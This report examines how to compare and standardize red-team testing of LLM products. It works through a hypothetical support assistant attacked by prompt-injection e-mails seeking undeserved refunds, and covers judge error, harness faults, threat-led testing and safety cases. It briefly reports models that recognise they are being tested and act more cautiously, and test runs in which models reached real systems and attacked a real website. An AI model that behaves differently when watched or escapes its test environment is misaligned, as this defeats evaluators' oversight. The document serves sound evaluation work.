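Two tests can use the same attacks, attempts and counting rule and still give misleading results if the judge makes different mistakes about each product. Let *α* be the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *F* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

*T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*).

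Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each system correctly. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

| Out of 100 attacks | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge recognizes | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
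| Reported successes | 46 | 60 |
| Correct judgments | 80 | 80 |

Something similar could happen with two support assistants if one refuses bluntly and the other writes, "I've passed your refund request to our team." A judge model that reads only the replies may count the second as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

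If the tester knows *T* and *F* for each product, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. But to estimate *T* and *F*, a person has to check a sample of replies from each product. The method also works poorly when successes are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks will report about 16 successes in 800 runs even if there are none. A person can quickly review those 16 replies, but would have to read the other 784 to find any successes the judge missed. For refunds, the tester can avoid most of this work by checking the payment records.

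Because of errors like these, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough." They also point out that comparable tests don't always need to be identical. A tester comparing an assistant for French-speaking customers with one for English-speaking customers needs the same definition of an undeserved refund for both, but e-mails in each language.

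### When government institutes ran the same tests

Government AI safety institutes have tried to get matching results from shared tests. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described a pilot in which teams from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public test questions. The teams' experts met weekly.

On a set of grade-school math problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and output logs and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

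On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The UK team got a score of 73.3, Singapore's got 77.5, and the US team, which had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, got 82.7. The UK and US reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which covered only chance variation. Someone who saw only the UK result would have had no reason to expect that another competent team could score nine points higher.

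These tests were easy to compare because a math problem has one right answer and nobody was attacking the model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise closer to security testing. Nine participants examined how AI agents handled fraud and leaks of sensitive information, including tasks with malicious instructions hidden in files. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, with 156 tasks in each language. Both people and two models judged the results.

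One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A comparison between languages that relied on either judge would therefore have mixed differences in the agents' behavior with differences in the judge's errors. Annotators who saw the same record of an agent's actions also sometimes disagreed about whether it showed harm, and some chose "not applicable" more readily than others.

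The agents' average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, but an agent could also fail by refusing harmless work or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools, so the rates don't show that one was twice as secure. A shop owner who compares pass rates for two assistants may likewise be comparing how well they do their jobs.

South Korea's team varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in one agent's average pass rate. This is consistent with the Llama 2 experiment, where the average for single responses also changed little. A buyer can't tell from the South Korean result whether temperature affects the chance that at least one of many attacks gets through.

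The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do.

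The guidance excludes red-team testing, but the distinction is useful there too. If the shop owner wants to know which assistant better resists 80 particular e-mails, testers should send those e-mails to both. They should instead tailor their attacks to each assistant, and spend equal time on both, if the owner wants to know which would be harder for a determined thief to rob.

### Mistakes that the results don't show

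The three institutes found the faults in the math test because they had each other's results and code. A company that hires only one firm has no second result that might lead it to suspect a fault.

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document similar faults in their own work. They checked five public safety benchmarks by making small edits to the questions. A harmless formatting change shouldn't affect a model's score much, while a change in meaning sometimes should.

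On two of the benchmarks, their program stored one kind of formatting edit in a place that the scoring code never read, so those questions all reached the scorer unchanged. A check of another part of the program suggested that fewer than 2% of the edits had failed. Without a closer look, the researchers could have reported that a benchmark was stable under reformatting when they hadn't reformatted its questions.

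In another test, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing the first fault, the researchers introduced a new one that made some differences come out as exactly zero. They noticed it only when they inspected the detailed output.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone treats such an audit as firm evidence. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks weren't yet in place. The study covers only two small models and doesn't test security, so it can't show how common these mistakes are in commercial work. It does show that careful people can make them and still get plausible numbers.

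A test of the support assistant could go wrong in the same way. If the testing program puts each malicious instruction in an e-mail attachment, and the assistant doesn't open attachments, it would pass all 80 checks without reading any of the attacks. The firm could follow the guide's list of attacks exactly, and the buyer would still see "80 of 80". A tester can catch this fault by first sending a harmless instruction the same way and confirming that it reaches the model.

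### What the hackers wanted standardized

Some of the bluntest critics of AI red teaming want more shared structure. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, produced jointly by the hacker conference and the University of Chicago, argues in a section titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure."

Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, writes there that developers' documentation of what their models should do is fragmented and their published evaluations are inadequate. This makes results hard to compare because testers need to know what counts as a failure. If the support assistant's maker never says whether the assistant may refund small orders without proof of purchase, one firm will report such a refund as a successful attack and another will ignore it.

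Cattell wants standard formats for evaluations and a system for reporting flaws in AI models. The Almanack uses CVE as its example, a public catalog that assigns a number to each known software flaw. With a similar catalog for AI, a client could at least tell whether two firms had found the same flaw. Cattell also says that a flaw report should combine a narrative with statistical proof, and that AI security should aim to make attacks expensive and short-lived. That aim suggests a different measure for comparing assistants, such as how many hours and e-mails a tester needed to get the first undeserved refund.

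But any such measure depends on the tester. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the AI Village's 2024 exercise, in which all participants used the same open-source testing framework, Inspect, and reported flaws in a single model. Nearly 500 people took part, but only 48 earned bounties. Some of the others may have tried for just a few minutes, so the difference may not reflect skill alone, but the same tools and target clearly didn't produce the same results. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event, so a client can't rely on experience alone to predict who will do well.

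Testing firms may also specialize in either AI models or conventional software, as the red teams that Sinha and colleagues describe tend to do. One firm of each kind could complete the same checklist and still examine the assistant very differently.

To compare firms directly, a client could give each one a copy of the assistant with known weaknesses, as researchers did when they tested payment-card scanners on their fake shop. A small trial of this kind won't reveal much about which firm is better. If there are ten planted weaknesses and two equally good firms each have a 60% chance of finding any one of them, their totals will differ by two or more about half the time.

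### What a standard test harness adds and costs

A test harness is a program that sends attacks to a product and records what happens. If every firm uses the same harness with the same settings, each product gets the same attacks and the same number of attempts, and the same counting rule and judge are applied to the results. This removes several differences between the two firms that tested the shop owner's assistants, differences that a written guide may leave in place.

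Detailed logs are nearly as valuable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that people usually can't correct an unfair comparison later unless the testers kept very detailed records. The first firm made only one attempt at each attack, so its result can't be adjusted to match the second firm's. But if the second firm logged all ten of its attempts at each attack, the owner could ask it to count only the first, which would make its result more comparable to the first firm's.

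A shared harness needs separate code to connect to each product, since one assistant may receive e-mail while another uses a chat window, and that code can contain faults like those Li and colleagues found. A harness also favors attacks that a program can score. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can measure easily, so testers should check the automatic scores against human judgments. Because the attacks are fixed, developers can also prepare for them.

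Products may also respond differently to the same test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In the international exercise, both agents sometimes seemed aware that they were in a simulation, at least twice in English for one and five times for the other. If one support assistant recognizes the test and behaves more cautiously than it does with customers, it will look safer than it is.

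A shared guide by itself mainly ensures that firms look at similar kinds of weakness, which isn't enough to make their scores comparable. With a shared harness as well, a tester can reasonably compare how two assistants respond to the same known attacks, as long as the tester runs enough attempts and checks the judge on both. This still can't show which assistant would better withstand a skilled thief, because that also requires people who adapt their attacks and put equal effort into each assistant.

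A large buyer could get closer to that answer by paying one firm to spend the same number of days attacking each assistant. The firm would learn from the first test and probably attack the second assistant more effectively, so the buyer would ideally hire another firm to test them in the opposite order.

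## Ways to keep a common minimum without overstating it

The support assistant's maker can keep the 80 checks as a minimum and still limit what anyone may claim based on them. There are at least nine ways to do this, but few have been properly tested.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A required baseline, with hours reserved for open-ended testing | The list uses up all the time | In ordinary software, each kind of testing found flaws the other missed, but no trial of a fixed split seems to exist |
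| Repeated runs of high-impact checks | One pass can hide an attack that works occasionally | Government testers measured the effect on an AI agent |
| Reports that name the version, access, attempts and untested areas | Buyers read too much into a pass | Financial authorities use similar reports, but whether buyers understand them better is untested |
| Expiry after a material change | An old result looks current | Proposed, with one worked example |
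| Bounties for new findings | The list contains only known attacks | Public contests have found many attacks, but routine use by small vendors is untested |
| Assessors whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays | The tester has a reason to please the vendor | One field experiment, on pollution audits |
| Threat-led testing | Fixed attacks don't reflect a particular company's enemies | In regular use in finance, without a published comparison of tested and untested firms |
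| Safety cases | A score takes the place of an argument | Decades of use, with disputed results |
| A right to learn about faulty tests later | Nobody tells clients that the test environment was faulty | Proposed only |

### Reserving time and repeating the costly checks

A client can easily see whether a tester completed the list, so the contract has to protect work outside it. The contract could require the tester to spend half of the testing hours on attacks that aren't on the list and to keep a log of what they tried and why they gave up. The client could use the log to check that the tester tried ideas of their own, though not to judge whether those ideas were good.

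In Elder and colleagues' study of OpenMRS, exploratory and systematic testing each found flaws that no other method found, so a client who drops either one loses coverage. A tester with no ideas about what to try may still waste the hours reserved for exploratory testing.

Testers should most often repeat the checks where a single successful attack would do the most harm. An attack that gets the assistant to pay out money is worth running a thousand times, while one that gets a rude reply may need only ten runs. CAISI's repeated attacks on an AI agent show how much testers can miss when they run an attack only once. But repetition doesn't help with attacks that aren't on the checklist.

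### Reports that expire

Kaur's reporting template already covers most of the numbers a careful reader needs. It is harder to keep those numbers with the result when the maker's sales staff shorten it. A tester can put the main limits in the same sentence as the result, and the contract can let the maker quote that sentence only in full. But a tester who wants repeat business may not enforce that clause.

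The contract can also make the attestation letter lapse when the product changes. It should list in advance which changes count, because a maker who has just switched models has a reason to call the switch minor. For the support assistant, the list would include a new model, new standing instructions, a new tool and wider permissions, but not an edited help article. The letter also needs an expiry date, since attackers learn new methods even if the product stays the same.

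*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed certificate with results that update continuously, much as security teams already monitor their controls. Lupo, Vo and Locke compared 13 AI auditing frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked continuous monitoring. Their own framework did better, but on a benchmark they designed. They tried the framework on one case, applying Australian AI guidance to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

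Continuously updated results would show when a model upgrade had brought back an old weakness. But they would favor weaknesses that a program can check for, and a maker who sees the same checks every night can tune the product to pass them. The support assistant's maker could rerun the automated checks after every change and pay for new open-ended testing only after a major change.

### Rewards for findings and a say over the assessor

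A bounty pays people outside the company for each new weakness they report. This gives them a reason to look beyond the checklist, unlike a tester who earns the same fee even if they find nothing. The company can also turn each accepted report into a new check, which shortens the delay between discovering a weakness and testing for it.

The contests described earlier are good evidence that prizes attract successful attacks, but those contests had famous targets. If a small company offers a bounty and hears nothing, perhaps nobody tried. The company would also have to provide a copy of the assistant that can't pay out real money, and spend time sorting through bad reports, so a bounty works better as a supplement to a test than as a substitute for one.

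Bounties don't determine who runs the main test. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment and central payment were part of a package that made auditors far more honest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest. It defines "third party" as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which still allows the company to choose and pay them.

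Kim and colleagues offer assessors interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence. The work deals with AI systems in general, so it provides little evidence on whether an assessor would catch a malicious e-mail.

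### How financial regulators test without a fixed list

Banks have a regulated alternative to the fixed list, called threat-led testing. Specialists first study who might attack a particular institution and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on its live systems. The UK has run one such scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes it as "a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology", although every assessment must meet minimum criteria.

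The European Central Bank (ECB) hosts the center that coordinates a similar scheme, TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The institution lists its critical functions and sets at least one target, called a flag, for each system in scope. A public authority checks the scope.
2. An intelligence company writes at least three attack scenarios, covering loss of service, tampering with data and leaks.
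3. Testers attack for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the institution knows, so its defenders react as they would to a real attack.
4. Testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the institution plans its repairs.
5. The authority signs an attestation.

The scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook", and testers should devise another route if one fails. If they get stuck, the institution can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next layer. Testers of the support assistant could similarly assume that an e-mail has already fooled the model and check what the payment service allows.

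TIBER-EU therefore standardizes the roles, documents and minimum duration, but not the attacks. Its tests have no pass or fail result. The attestation includes the dates, the number of days of active testing and any in-scope functions that the testers didn't reach. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Such an attestation for the support assistant would give a buyer more information than the phrase "independently tested", but it wouldn't help much in ranking two products.

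In both schemes, the institution still hires the testers. CBEST requires it to use accredited companies, and under TIBER-EU the authority can object to a tester who doesn't meet the requirements. These safeguards are weaker than random assignment. But the authority also checks the scope, so it can catch a client who leaves the payment service out of the test, an omission that the repeated measurements in Gujarat would miss.

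The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to do threat-led tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. An ECB guide (2025) explains that only DORA and its technical standards are binding and that they take precedence over TIBER-EU.

Published results give some support to checklists. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords kept in spreadsheets. A decent checklist would have covered most of these, and an institution that fixed them first would get more from its expensive testers.

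The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective", but it also helps run the scheme. Its report doesn't compare tested firms with similar untested ones, so it can't show how many breaches the testing prevented. The report also doesn't describe attacks on LLM applications.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, rather than with a list, and supports that claim with an argument based on evidence. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and AI developers have recently started using it.

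The support assistant's maker might claim that strangers' e-mails can't cost a shop more than $200 a day. The argument would be that the payment service blocks any refund above $50 and limits total refunds to $200 a day, whatever the model outputs, and that only the shop's owner can change those limits. The evidence would include tests that send requests directly to the payment service and a review of who can change the settings.

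Writing the case out like this shows that the 80 e-mail checks have almost no bearing on the claim. It also shows what could make the claim false, such as a thief taking over the owner's account. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a classification in which testing and red teaming are only one kind of evidence, alongside others such as expert judgment and explanations of how a model works.

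But safety cases can become paperwork too. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on it would have identified the fire risk and avoided the loss.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The Haddon-Cave Review concludes that the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

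According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. An independent adviser was therefore not enough to prevent the failure.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and few even knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or reduced when officials approved the case during a PowerPoint session. He called the wider problem "paper safety" and noted that the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry had already heard similar complaints, including that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

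Even so, Haddon-Cave considered safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases". He also agreed with two University of York specialists that a case should argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe, which leaves room to list what still needs fixing. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA.

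Haddon-Cave's advice to write the case in-house can be combined with the advice to use outside assessors if the maker's engineers write the argument and an outsider tries to find flaws in it. He also cites a warning that projects often have someone to build the case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk repeating the mistake. In their view, the argument in most work on AI safety cases is that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, the argument is based mostly on careful engineering decisions from the start, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues come from the safety-assurance field, so they naturally favor its methods. Sujan et al. (2016), however, cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

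### When the test itself was faulty

Some faults are discovered only after the client has the report. A 2026 opinion column in SC Media opens with several AI security evaluations that went wrong. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In an OpenAI test conducted by the evaluation company Irregular, an environment that should have been isolated could reach the internet. The made-up name of a target matched a real website, which the model then attacked. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue in one test scenario.

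A fault in shared testing equipment can thus affect several clients, but a typical contract covers only a client's own engagement. The column proposes three additions:

- The tester keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the test program, the network rules, the targets, and the model and safeguards used.
- The tester notifies every client whose runs used a faulty setup, even if the fault came to light during another client's test.
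- Clients can ask the tester to check their past runs against a fault and tell them the result.

The column is mainly about tests that escape onto real systems. The same record could also reveal a false pass, such as one from a program that put every attack in an attachment the assistant never opened. If the tester discovered the flaw in June, it could use the record to identify which of its clients' March results were worthless.

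The column proposes these contract terms but gives no example of a company that has adopted them. They would also protect the wrong party in the support assistant's case, because the tester's client is the maker, not the online shops. To protect the shops, the maker would have to promise in its own contracts with them to pass on any notice.

### The support assistant's five days again

The maker can apply several of these ideas without paying for another day of the tester's time. The tester still has 28 hours for testing and one day for the report. The maker does have to provide a test copy of the assistant and direct access to the payment service, where it has now set limits of $50 per refund and $200 a day.

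| Choice | What the tester does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | Writes the attack program, confirms that a harmless instruction reaches the model, and confirms that the program notices a deliberate refund | 6 |
| Automate | Runs 60 checks at least ten times each, then reads the flagged replies and a sample of the rest | 2 |
| Repeat | Has the program run five of those 60, all refund attacks, 1,000 times each and check the payment records | Included above |
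| Do by hand | Completes 12 checks that need judgment, at 15 minutes each | 3 |
| Test the limits | Sends refund requests directly to the payment service | 3 |
| Drop | Leaves out eight checks | 0 |
| Explore | Tries attacks that aren't on the list | 14 |

Five of the dropped checks concern features the assistant lacks, such as reading images. The other three concern the model's training data, which the tester can't inspect because the maker rents the model. The report should list those three as untested.

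The program makes 5,550 runs, which would cost about $460 at the price of Irarrázaval's e-mail challenge. The tester starts them in the first two days and explores in the next two, beginning with any odd replies from the baseline. Fourteen hours is enough to try the two-step trick with the customer note, but the tester might not think of it.

Suppose that no attack produces an undeserved refund. The report may then claim:

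- "In March, five refund attacks e-mailed to version 2.3 failed in all 1,000 runs of each, so each one, in that wording, probably works less than 0.3% of the time."
- "With access to the payment service, one tester spent 14 hours on other attacks and got no undeserved refund, but did not test the model's training data or attacks that take more than two days."

It may not claim:

- "The assistant is protected against prompt injection."
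- "Testing shows that our assistant is safer than its competitors."

The first of these covers untried attacks, and the second covers untested products. Some risk remains even if the permitted sentences are true. An attack that works just under 0.3% of the time gives a thief who sends 100 e-mails about a 26% chance of at least one success. The daily limit matters more to the shop than that percentage because it caps the loss.

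### Cost, small firms and scarce skills

Threat-led testing is not feasible for the support assistant's maker. TIBER-EU requires 12 weeks of active testing, compared with four days for the assistant, and a test that uses all the time allowed for preparation and follow-up can take more than a year. The ECB treats one test every three years as normal because of the cost, and designed the scheme mainly for important institutions with mature technology. In 2024, the Bank of England and its fellow regulators introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms, but it is still limited to the financial sector.

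Careful wording and an expiry date cost the maker almost nothing, except perhaps some sales. Repeated runs cost a few hundred dollars once someone has written the program. These and the refund limits are the obvious places for a small company to start. A safety case of a page or two is also affordable, and a longer one might be worse, given Haddon-Cave's complaint about documents written to look impressive.

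Independent selection of testers is harder because someone other than the maker has to pay them. A small shop can't afford to, but a marketplace that sells support assistants to thousands of shops could charge each vendor a fee, choose the testers and set the scope of the tests. This would follow the Gujarat model fairly closely. But the marketplace earns money from the vendors, so it might prefer not to fail many of them.

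The main constraint is the supply of skilled testers. Even the ECB makes exceptions for institutions that can't find testers who meet its minimum requirements, as long as they take steps to reduce the added risk, and the attestation records the exception where applicable. Kim and colleagues argue for standard materials partly because many organizations lack the resources to design their own assessments. A testing company could send a beginner to run the support assistant's baseline for two days and a specialist to explore for the next two. The specialist could then cover twice as many clients as by doing all four days alone, and the beginner would learn by watching the specialist test beyond the checklist.
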